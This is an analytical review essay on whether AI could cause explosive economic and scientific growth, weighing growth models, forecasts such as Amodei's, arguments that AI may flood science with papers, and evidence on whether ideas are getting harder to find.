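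Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for sigma from a survey of estimates for the US economy, which finds that 0.45 to 0.87 is plausible. But these estimates measure how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy, and analysis may be a much poorer replacement for laboratory experiments. The formula also overstates the increase in output when machines are scarce. If AI could add only nine times the human effort on each task, output could rise tenfold at most, even with full automation. In 2023, all the world's computing hardware could have run perhaps 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the number of people working in the United States.

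Clancy's main answer was that earlier automation, not just computers, should already have had this effect. Machines replaced dockers and assembly-line workers, companies could build as many of those machines as they wanted, and the workers took other jobs, but growth stayed steady. He saw no reason why automating thinking should be different.

Besiroglu replied that earlier machines each automated a small piece of production, and a company often had to make expensive changes to everything around a machine to benefit from it. An AI system able to do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once and fit into existing ways of working. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine, whereas AI developers can often extend what a model does by training it with more computing power.

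Here he drew on *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) for the idea that research can grow much faster when it relies on computing than when it relies on people. Suppose, for example, that a 1 percent increase in computing raises research output by 0.1 percent. Ten times as much computing then raises output by 26 percent. If research comes to rely more on computing, so that a 1 percent increase raises output by 0.5 percent, ten times as much computing more than triples output.

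Clancy pointed out that AI developers had increased their computing power enormously over the previous decade without any visible effect on economic growth. That was a fair point in 2023, but AI systems at the time could do few whole jobs, so both sides would have expected them to have little effect on growth.

They also disagreed about what happens at the bottlenecks. If thinking becomes cheap and manufacturing doesn't, manufacturing takes up more of what people spend, and investors can earn more by automating it. Besiroglu expected these profits to attract a vastly larger research effort. He thought that if machines were very poor substitutes for people, explosive growth would come later but more suddenly, because automating the last tasks would release all the productivity those tasks had been holding back.

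Clancy agreed that high prices attract research, and that many studies confirm it. But he said this had always been true. Wages rose throughout the twentieth century, which raised the reward for replacing workers, and the United States spent far more on research, yet growth didn't accelerate. This seems to me a better answer than his point about dockers, because it doesn't depend on what kind of machine is doing the work. If high prices cleared bottlenecks quickly, we should have seen some sign of it during a century of rising wages.

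Both found regulation harder to predict. Besiroglu noted that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60 percent a year, which makes it roughly ten thousand times cheaper after a decade. Governments would then need to watch almost everyone to enforce a ban. He also thought the money at stake would push them to remove rules that stood in the way. Clancy objected that this reasoning assumes its conclusion, because if bottlenecks limit AI's value, governments won't feel much pressure to change the rules.

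Clancy ended by suggesting, more generally, that if pure reasoning can't forecast an economy transformed by AI, intelligence may be less powerful than its admirers think, and AI may change the world less as a result. Besiroglu, who had started by putting the chance of explosive growth at 65 percent, ended by saying that the evidence could reasonably support any estimate from 25 to 75 percent.

Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at similar odds by rating nine objections separately. They give regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and faulty statistics each a 10 to 33 percent chance of blocking explosive growth. The other four, which include physical limits and a preference for human-made goods, get 1 to 10 percent each. If the chances were 20 percent for each of the first five and 5 percent for each of the rest, explosive growth would have only a 27 percent chance if the objections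 were independent. But they expect the objections to be correlated, since AI that can get around one obstacle can probably get around others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly everything. They also call any estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low, which would rule out most of Clancy's range.

### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicts a speed-up of similar size without using a growth model. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggests that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years.

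Amodei's timeline starts when someone builds what he calls powerful AI, which he also describes as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and able to work alone for days or weeks. Millions of copies would run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run.

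Amodei doesn't think such a country could solve everything at once. Extra intelligence may add little when something else is scarce, just as an air force with no spare planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He calls the gain from a little more intelligence the "marginal returns to intelligence" and wants researchers to estimate it task by task.

Amodei concedes much to the sceptics. Like Clancy, he expects slow experiments, laws and people's habits to cause delays, and he accepts that physics sets absolute limits. He adds that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly better computer could predict them only slightly further ahead. But he expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals.

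He bases his estimate for biology on the view that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. The gene-editing method CRISPR is one of his examples. He believes powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

He gives several reasons. The same few scientists often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general tool for editing genes. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on many at once.

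This evidence is suggestive, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. We now know that CRISPR was worth pursuing, but it is hard to count the equally promising ideas that would have wasted 25 years. The argument also needs to show that making discoveries ten times as often would make progress ten times as fast. If major discoveries drive half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, progress is only five and a half times as fast. Reaching ten times would require the rest of biology to speed up as much, and Amodei says that it mostly would.

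Clinical trials are the obvious place where AI might not speed up progress as much. Amodei blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, because researchers need huge trials to detect small benefits. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. He thinks his forecast would hold if each drug took about a year and many drugs were in trials at the same time. Trials that short work best for treatments with large, quick effects. Amodei's list of possible achievements also includes doubling the human lifespan, which he admits nobody could confirm within ten years.

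He doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year, since some experiments have to follow others and researchers can't get everything right the first time. He also expects that using AI to build better AI will matter less than many people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what the better AI can do.

Amodei has held the same view since. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay on the risks of AI, repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he said the country of geniuses was just a few years away. He runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing this, although he says he wrote relatively little about AI's benefits for years partly to avoid sounding like a propagandist.

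### Models that simulate the feedback

Some economists have built models that follow the feedback from year to year. In *GATE* (2025), a model by Epoch AI, investment buys computing power and pays for better chips and algorithms. More computing power lets AI do more tasks, and do each on a larger scale. Output rises, and part of it pays for more computing. Users can change the assumptions, such as how much computing full automation needs and how easily AI replaces people.

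GATE assumes that enough computing power will automate any task, and this assumption drives the growth in the model. The model leaves out shortages of data and treats the list of tasks as fixed, though new ones may appear. It also assumes a planner who invests in the best way for society and, in the standard version, can foresee how AI will develop. An optional setting makes investors uncertain, which would probably slow their investment.

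GATE leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI. Research in the model improves chips and software, and the economy grows because digital workers become more numerous and capable. The model can therefore show how an economy might accelerate, but not whether drugs or batteries would improve faster.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors, each of which can help the others. For instance, better software helps people design chips, and better chips help people write software. The authors call this the technological feedback loop. In a second, economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

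The technological and economic loops can together accelerate progress even if neither is strong enough to do so alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in technology leads to a further 0.7 percent through the technological loop and 0.4 percent through the economic one. Each round of improvement is then 1.1 times as large as the last, so progress accelerates. With only one loop, each round would be smaller than the last, and the effect would die away.

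In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, software research is fully automated, along with 5 percent of research in other sectors. Within six years the model reaches a singularity, the point by which its equations stop being usable. The other sectors need surprisingly little automation for this to happen. However, the result depends on AI taking over *all* software research and on more research continuing to improve software.

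Davidson, Halperin and colleagues start with software because, as their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have said they plan to use their AI models to develop the next ones. Other feedback loops would probably take longer. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback could speed up change by 10 or even 100 times without superintelligent AI, but that some loops may need 5 to 20 years rather than a few months.

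Davidson and colleagues also test what happens when some tasks remain bottlenecks. Growth still becomes explosive if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Clancy's model has the same exception, so Clancy and Davidson's team disagree less about the equations than about how fast the last human tasks will disappear.

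## The case that AI could bring more papers without more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will help scientists publish far more papers. They argue that this could widen the gap between output and progress, or even slow progress. Clancy and the people who expect explosive growth mostly assume instead that doing some research tasks faster at least does no harm.

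### The production-progress paradox

Scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor argue that progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. They call this the production-progress paradox. For example, Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s. The scientists rated the later discoveries about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people were doing research by the 1980s.

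Narayanan and Kapoor admit that each measure has flaws, and that although progress has clearly slowed relative to the number of papers and researchers, its absolute pace is harder to judge. Steady progress from growing effort could mean that discoveries are getting harder to make, as Bloom and colleagues believe, in which case more research output would still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this explains much, because better instruments keep opening new fields with easy discoveries, such as molecular biology. They take more seriously the idea that science is slowing partly because it produces so many papers.

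Narayanan and Kapoor compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay comes from a toll booth. If the booth lets through 1,000 cars an hour, a wider road only gets drivers to the queue sooner. In economists' terms, the booth is a bottleneck and sigma is close to zero. Clancy could accept all of that, but the analogy explains only why extra lanes don't help. Science would end up worse off only if the extra traffic slowed down the booth itself, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest several ways this could happen.

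### Attention, errors and understanding

Scientists have limited time to read papers. Suppose a field publishes 2,000 papers a year and each researcher reads 200 of them. If AI doubles the number of papers and each researcher still reads 200, they read a twentieth of the field instead of a tenth. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Chu and Evans, who found that when a field publishes a flood of papers, researchers turn to papers that are already famous. It is then harder for new ideas to get noticed, and scientists have less reason to risk time on them.

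Universities make this worse by judging researchers on how much they publish. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel prize in physics, said that no university would hire him today because he wouldn't seem productive enough. A scientist who spends years on one risky idea may end up with a single paper, while a colleague who runs safe experiments on well-known molecules publishes ten. AI makes safe papers like these even easier to produce.

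AI also makes it easier to publish mistakes. Even before chatbots, Narayanan and Kapoor found that misused machine learning had caused errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Other researchers examined over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI and found none that had produced a clinically useful tool. Peer reviewers rarely check the code behind a paper, and often can't. Researchers had promised to share the data and code behind 1,800 biomedical papers, but never did for 93 percent of them. A faulty result can mislead other scientists for years, without the loss of customers that a software company would suffer for a faulty product.

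These figures come from places where people looked for errors, so they don't give an error rate for AI-assisted research in general. The errors in the 600 papers came from scientists using tools they didn't fully understand, and AI that can write and check code might make fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention two projects that already use AI to find mistakes in published papers, but think journals and funders will have to reward such work before it becomes common.

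Another worry is that machine-learning models can predict well without explaining anything. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them to the old model of astronomy that put the Earth at the centre. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, astronomers added a small circle to its orbit. This made the predictions very accurate, but adding circles would never have led anyone to put the Sun at the centre. AI could likewise keep a wrong theory in use by making its predictions good enough. In an experiment Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Vafa and colleagues trained an AI model on 10 million planetary orbits. It predicted orbits very well but did not learn the law of gravity.

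Better prediction can let scientists keep an old theory, but it can also give them a reason to change it. Kepler's version of the Sun-centred model eventually predicted the planets' positions far better than the older tables did, which helped persuade astronomers to accept it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that solving a problem is often less valuable than what people learn along the way, so using AI to skip the learning can lose the more valuable part. Their best example predates modern AI. The mathematician William Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, that other people left the field. His papers were hard to follow, and mathematicians get credit for proving theorems, so few had a reason to learn the subject once he had proved the most important ones. Thurston thought that many interesting questions remained and that neighbouring fields would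 have advanced faster if people had stayed.

This is one man's account of one field, but it shows how a very fast problem-solver could slow a subject's progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that pure mathematics is an extreme case, because its whole purpose is understanding. A weather forecast, by contrast, is useful even if nobody knows how the computer produced it.

### The Fields medallists' declaration

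On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao (2026), one of the 25, announced it on social media and invited others to sign. The declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* (Howlett, 2026).

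The medallists accept that AI can now solve important problems, but they object to AI companies using famous problems to measure how capable their models are. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, summarises their reasoning in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). Famous problems have been landmarks for mathematicians because solving one usually took a new insight or method. Other mathematicians then discussed the solution, simplified it and, sometimes decades later, put it in textbooks. Solving problems is therefore only a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for it. If companies mass-produce verdicts of "true" or "false", the number of solved problems can rise without mathematicians understanding more.

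They also complain that companies have rushed to announce some solutions without explaining the new ideas properly or crediting earlier work. They worry about students too, because students learn to do research by working on problems. And they argue that even correct and original ideas from AI need mathematicians to develop them and connect them to the rest of the subject.

The medallists know as well as anyone how a proof turns into an idea that other people can use, so their judgement deserves some weight. But they are warning about what might happen, and their own profession is at stake. Whether they are right also depends on what counts as progress. If progress in mathematics means that *people* understand more, then learning is an essential task that can never be automated, and mathematics can't advance faster than people can learn. If progress means knowing which statements are true,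 or having theorems that engineers can apply, AI can speed it up a great deal.

A month earlier, Tao wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) that most of the public debate was about what AI tools would be able to do. The declaration assumes much of that ability and discusses what mathematicians want from it.

### What happens to scientists who use AI

The largest study of the subject is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, by Hao, Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which ones used AI. The model's classifications agreed well with those of human experts. It identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, 0.75 percent of the total.

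Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for the others. Teams that used AI were also smaller, with 5.6 people instead of 6.9, and having fewer junior scientists accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Clancy had said that shrinking teams would make him take explosive growth more seriously. But this result compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't, and doesn't show that research teams in general have begun to shrink.

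Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics the papers covered by using another language model to place each paper at a point in an abstract space, with papers on similar topics close together. They then compared how far equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers extended from their centres. The AI batches typically extended 4.63 percent less far. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of about 200 subfields. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22 percent less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people work on a popular topic without engaging with each other.

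It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Scientists who take up a new method early may be more ambitious or better funded than their colleagues, and would have published more anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers looked alike and still found an advantage for AI users. That comparison rules out some selection effects but not, for example, differences in ambition that show up later, and they say they can't fully establish cause. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, a blog post about the study, makes the same point about the career benefits.

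The narrowing is even harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cluster where data is plentiful, but this could happen without any scientist changing topic, because AI methods are most useful to people who already have a lot of data. AI papers were also less than 1 percent of the total, so they can't have shrunk the range of science as a whole by much. They would do so only if AI use became common and drew people away from other questions. There is also some evidence against narrowing, since the papers that cited a given AI paper covered 3.46 percent more ground than those that cited a non-AI paper.

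Most of the data also comes from before chatbots, when using AI usually meant training a model on a dataset. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, studied the newer tools using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review), 28,000 peer review reports and 246 million records of people opening papers online. After scientists began using language models to help write their papers, their output rose by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on their field and background.

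This study separates cause from selection better than Hao's does. Kusumegi and colleagues compared the change in each scientist's output after adoption with the change among similar scientists who hadn't adopted, so lasting differences in talent or ambition can't explain the result. But the timing of adoption still could. A scientist with three projects nearly finished has a good reason to try a writing tool that month, and would have posted the three papers anyway.

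If the number of real discoveries didn't change, a rise in output of this size would mean 19 to 47 percent fewer discoveries per paper. Kusumegi and colleagues can't say whether that happened, but they did find that complex, polished writing, which used to go with better papers, goes with worse ones among papers written with a language model. Editors and readers can no longer use good prose as a quick guide to which papers deserve attention, just as reviewers face more submissions. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about attention more directly than anything in Hao's study.

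However, scientists who used language models read and cited a wider range of earlier work, including books and newer, less famous papers. Tools for searching and writing may broaden what scientists read, even if tools for analysing data draw them towards the same datasets.

AlphaFold provides better evidence against narrowing. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on proteins whose structure was unknown before AlphaFold with research on proteins whose structure was already known. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. Selection is less of a problem here because the study compares proteins, not scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't. If scientists crowd into topics with plenty of data, it makes sense that AlphaFold drew some of them out by filling in missing data. But Hill and Stein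 found no sign so far that early-stage drug development was moving to the newly mapped proteins.

### When AI makes scientists bolder

AI may push scientists towards safe questions or bold ones, depending on how capable it is. The economist Joshua Gans models this in *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (2025). He places questions along a line, like doses of a drug. Similar questions tend to have similar answers, so a doctor who knows the effects of 10 mg and 50 mg can guess the effect of 30 mg. Guesses get worse as the gap between known answers widens. A scientist must decide how far beyond the last known answer to go. A long step covers more ground but leaves a wider gap to fill with guesses.

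Without AI, a step of length d is worth:

value = d − d²/(6q)

Here q is how much imprecision the people who use the research can tolerate. If a gap is within AI's range, AI fills it perfectly and the step is worth the full d. AI doesn't help at all with wider gaps.

Suppose q is 20 mg and research costs almost nothing. Without AI, the best step is 60 mg, which is worth 30. The table shows what happens as AI improves.

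| Range of the AI | Value of a step that matches the range | Value of the usual 60 mg step | What the scientist does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mg | 20 | 30 | ignores AI and steps 60 mg |
| 40 mg | 40 | 30 | shortens the step to 40 mg |
| 80 mg | 80 | 60 | lengthens the step to 80 mg |

Gans calls the middle row "working to the AI". This case does not arise if research is expensive enough, because scientists would already be taking shorter steps.

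Gans doesn't see the shorter step as a loss, because perfect answers across a forty-milligram range of doses are worth more to doctors than guesses across sixty. But the scientists in his model care only about the immediate value of a discovery. For part of the middle range of AI quality, a planner who cared about later research would keep taking the longer steps. So moderately good AI could make science too cautious even by the model's own standards.

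In the table, the people who apply research use the AI. In another version of the paper, Gans also lets scientists use it and finds that this encourages them to fill gaps in established fields, because AI makes that work easier. Both versions assume that AI can't go beyond what people already know, which was a common view of language models in early 2025. That assumption no longer fits mathematics, where even Fields medallists accept that AI solves important open problems.

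*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) adds competition between firms. In its model, firms invent things by combining ideas, and combinations from distant fields are riskier but more valuable. AI makes distant combinations easier for a firm but also for its rivals, so each invention earns money for a shorter time. As machines take over more research tasks, firms first become bolder and then more cautious. With full automation, they stop combining distant ideas.

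That last result sounds alarming, but it comes straight from an assumption. For a given quality of AI, the authors make its power in research proportional to:

a^k × (1 − a)^(1 − k)

where a is the automation share and k is a number between 0 and 1. This expression is highest when a equals k and falls to zero when a reaches 1. In other words, they assume that AI without people contributes nothing new. Their reasons are that AI favours well-studied topics and gives competing researchers the same suggestions. Both are plausible problems with current tools, but neither implies that fully automated research would find nothing.

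### Replies to the argument

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". His reply appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), after more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration. Nguyen agrees that understanding gives mathematics its value, but argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding. For example, the classification of finite simple groups took decades and runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Many mathematicians may have to work together to understand what an AI system produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily bad.

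This is a good answer to the claim that a proof nobody fully grasps is worthless. It doesn't address Thurston's experience, where the proofs were fine but people no longer had a reason to study them.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) shares the medallists' concern about rushed announcements but denies that aiming AI at famous problems is itself harmful. Anyone with access to the models can now do this, so it will happen even if companies hold back. The paper also reports that OpenAI has set up an independent group of mathematicians to advise it on assessing and communicating new results. The group could help with credit and clear write-ups, but it wouldn't give students a reason to work on problems that AI can already solve.

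Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also mostly about universities. A company that makes batteries doesn't judge its engineers by how many papers they publish, and it soon finds out if a design doesn't work. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets provide some quality control that science lacks. So even if they are right about academic research, technology could speed up wherever companies can test the results themselves. Problems in academic research would slow technology only later, and only to the extent that companies rely on basic science from universities.

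A reader of a copy of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people who predict a century of progress in a decade are talking about future AI, while the essay is about the language models of mid-2025. The objection is largely right about errors and prediction without understanding, which better AI might fix. It is less convincing about attention and careers, because better AI would make papers even easier to produce, and universities would go on counting them.

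But if AI could also judge reliably which papers are correct and important, scientists wouldn't have to read through the rest, and evaluating research would speed up along with producing it. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to build tools of this kind, which find errors and improve people's understanding, instead of more tools for reviewing the literature. They expect scientific institutions to adapt in the long run. They also think a flood of easily produced papers might have one benefit, by finally forcing universities to stop judging scientists by how many they write.

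## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Narayanan and Kapoor blame much of the slowdown in science on how scientists publish, and they doubt that discoveries have become much harder to make. Many growth economists think they have. Their main evidence is a study by Bloom and colleagues, which found that further improvements keep taking more research. Clancy writes in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that the study became famous because it found this pattern in very different fields. If that is right, phi is well below 1, and AI research would have to keep expanding just to hold growth steady. If the slowdown has another cause, AI might speed up discovery without speeding up economic growth.

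### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues divide the yearly percentage improvement in a technology by the research effort behind it. Laboratories buy equipment and materials as well as hiring people, so the study measures effort by dividing total research spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

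In *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, Clancy gives the example of an industry that spent $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000, and so had the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. If it spent $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earned $80,000, it still had the equivalent of 1,000. Dividing spending by wages also partly adjusts for talent. If companies run out of brilliant scientists and hire ordinary ones at lower pay, spending rises by less than the headcount.

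Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while research effort by chip companies and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as a researcher in 1971. Estimates of the rise in research effort range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on which spending counts as chip research, but even the lowest implies a large fall in each researcher's contribution.

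For crops, the study compares growth in yields per acre with research on better seeds. A broader measure adds research on pesticides and other crop protection. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research effort on corn seed rose 23-fold in 40 years. Under the broader measure, research productivity fell less, and for cotton it rose.

In medicine, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year showed little trend after 1970, although drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Bloom and colleagues also compared the years of life saved by falling death rates with the number of clinical trials published on each disease. In the mid-1980s, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had been rising before the mid-1980s, so a field can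 apparently get easier before it gets harder. These results are also weaker than the ones for chips, because publications are a poor measure of effort if researchers have learned to get more papers out of each project.

For companies listed on the US stock market, the study measures progress by growth in sales, share value, staff or sales per worker. On average, their research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year, or 15-fold over three decades. For the whole US economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while TFP growth slowed somewhat. The table gives figures from the 2017 draft of the study.

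| Case | Change in research effort | Change in research productivity | Implied phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | −2.4 |
| Chips, 1971 to 2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 0.8 |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969 to 2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | −6.2 |
| Corn, including crop protection | up 5-fold | down 12-fold | −3.5 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | 1.9 |
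| New drugs, 1970 to 2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold | no estimate |
| Listed companies' sales, three decades | up 4-fold | down 9-fold | −0.1 |

The estimate of phi is 1 minus the ratio of research productivity's rate of decline to the technology's rate of growth. For chips that is 1 − 7/35, or 0.8. For the whole economy it is about 1 − 5.1/1.5, or −2.4. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet past progress in chips does far less to make further progress difficult. Chip research lost productivity quickly because companies spent heavily on it and the technology improved rapidly.

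These estimates assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of discoveries. If researchers duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many make only 68 percent more discoveries, research productivity for the whole economy still falls about 19-fold, instead of 41-fold.

### Percentages or bushels

Bloom and colleagues judge research against a standard of steady percentage growth. Clancy uses corn to show why some people object. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Since yields started at around 100 bushels, growth slowed from 1.5 percent a year to about 1 percent. Ideas therefore got harder to find by the study's standard, but not if research is judged by the number of bushels it adds each year.

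Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. They use percentages because growth theory does, and because incomes have grown by a fairly steady percentage for a long time. An early reaction, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, questioned this benchmark because innovations naturally add less to wellbeing as people get richer.

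The two standards disagree if phi is between 0 and 1. If phi is below 0, research is getting harder by both standards. Chips are the extreme case of disagreement. At 35 percent growth a year, a chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971. Each researcher was therefore adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors a year as in 1971, so it is odd to say that their productivity declined.

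The choice between percentages and absolute terms matters much less for the economy as a whole. TFP roughly tripled while research effort rose 23-fold, so research productivity fell more than tenfold even in absolute terms. The result for new drugs already uses a simple count. So the objection to percentages is a good reason to discount the chip result, but not the results for drugs or the whole economy.

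Clancy also reports that two critics of the study, Guzey and Rischel, argue that progress mostly consists of creating new kinds of technology, such as building cars instead of breeding faster horses. So improving any one technology might get harder while invention as a whole stays just as productive. Bloom and colleagues anticipated this objection, which is one reason they include the whole economy, where new industries count. Years of life saved also reflect every new kind of treatment, from chemotherapy to gene therapy.

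Guzey and Rischel reject TFP as a measure of innovation, and they have a point. The economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes part of the slowdown in US TFP growth since 2000 to people spending more on services and moving house less often. But the slowdown accounts for less than a factor of two in the 41-fold fall in research productivity. The rest comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort that didn't bring faster growth.

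### What patents add

In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection, which is that Bloom and colleagues measure research and growth but not the ideas that connect them. Bloom and colleagues attribute the widening gap between research and growth to ideas getting harder to find, but tighter regulation or weaker competition could produce the same gap. Fort and colleagues therefore ask separately whether research still produces patents and whether patents are still associated with growth.

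They used confidential census records to follow almost every private US employer outside farming from 1977 to 2021, and matched these companies to their patents. The original puzzle appears in these records too: research spending roughly tripled, but growth in sales per worker did not speed up. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose by about half.

This contradicts earlier studies, partly because those studies looked at a narrower group of companies. Patents per dollar did fall among publicly listed companies. But those companies' share of US patents fell from 63 to 55 percent, and manufacturers' share fell from more than 70 percent to 30 percent. Studies of listed companies or manufacturers therefore missed a growing part of American invention.

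Extra research also seems to bring an individual company more patents than it used to. A company that doubled its research spending could expect about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more by the 2010s. This doesn't prove that the spending caused the patents, since a company with a promising idea may raise its budget to pursue it. But Fort and colleagues point out that this bias would have to grow over time to produce the trend.

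They also looked for a decline in patenting shared by all companies, after accounting for the companies' research. They tried 18 combinations of patent measures, research measures and groups of companies, and found a clear decline in only two. But one of those two is the most obvious combination: patents granted relative to research spending, among all companies in the research surveys. On balance, the evidence favours their conclusion, though not every result does.

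Fort and colleagues find that companies whose stock of patents grew faster also increased their sales per worker faster, and that this link hasn't weakened. The part of growth that patents don't explain has declined, especially since 2002. So the economy gets less growth per patent than it did, but they don't find that patents have become less useful to the companies that own them.

*The Rising Returns to R&D: Ideas Are Not Getting Harder to Find* by Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) supports the same view. It belongs to an older line of research on how companies' research spending affects their productivity. A weakness of such studies is that a company's return on research can rise without the economy gaining much if the company is mainly taking customers from its rivals. Bloom and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that established firms now do more "defensive" research to protect their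 position.

A patent shows that an examiner judged an invention new and that someone thought it worth protecting, but not how much better it is than what came before. Companies also keep some inventions secret, and Fort and colleagues concede that these could be the ones that matter most for growth and are becoming scarce.

To account for patent quality, they count citations by other companies and "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both rose relative to research spending over the whole period, although breakthroughs surged with the personal computer and the internet and then fell back. The breakthrough measure removes anything that all patents in a given year have in common, so it could miss a general decline in novelty.

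Both studies could be partly right. If phi were 1, patents per unit of research would double whenever knowledge doubled. A rise of only 1.5 times implies a phi of about 0.6 if knowledge doubled over the period, or about 0.3 if it quadrupled. Steady percentage growth would then be getting harder to sustain, as Bloom and colleagues say, even though each unit of research produced more new ideas than before.

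This calculation treats every patent as an equal addition to knowledge, which is clearly wrong, so the exact values don't mean much. But the sign of phi matters because, in Aghion and colleagues' model, fully automating research leads to runaway growth if phi is above zero and to slowing growth if it is below. The estimate of phi is above zero when based on patents but below zero when based on TFP.

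### If the trouble comes after discovery

The essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, in *Asterisk*, uses the 2025 version of Fort's study to argue that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. Suppose seed companies keep breeding better corn, but farmers haven't heard of the new seeds or don't want to risk a harvest on them. Yields would stagnate, and by Bloom's method, crop research would appear to have become less productive.

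The essay mainly emphasizes how customers divide their spending between more and less productive companies. Suppose two companies each have half of a market, and one produces 100 units per worker and the other 50. The average, weighted by market share, is 75. If both companies improve by 10 percent, the average rises by 10 percent. But if the more productive company's share also falls to 40 percent, the average rises by less than 3 percent, even though both companies innovated just as much.

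Decker and colleagues, whom the essay cites, found a similar pattern in US census data. Companies' own productivity kept growing at its old rate, while less productive companies gained market share. Akcigit and Ates traced most of the loss of dynamism to a fall in the rate at which lagging companies catch up with leaders. The essay offers several possible reasons, such as market power and regulation, without settling on one.

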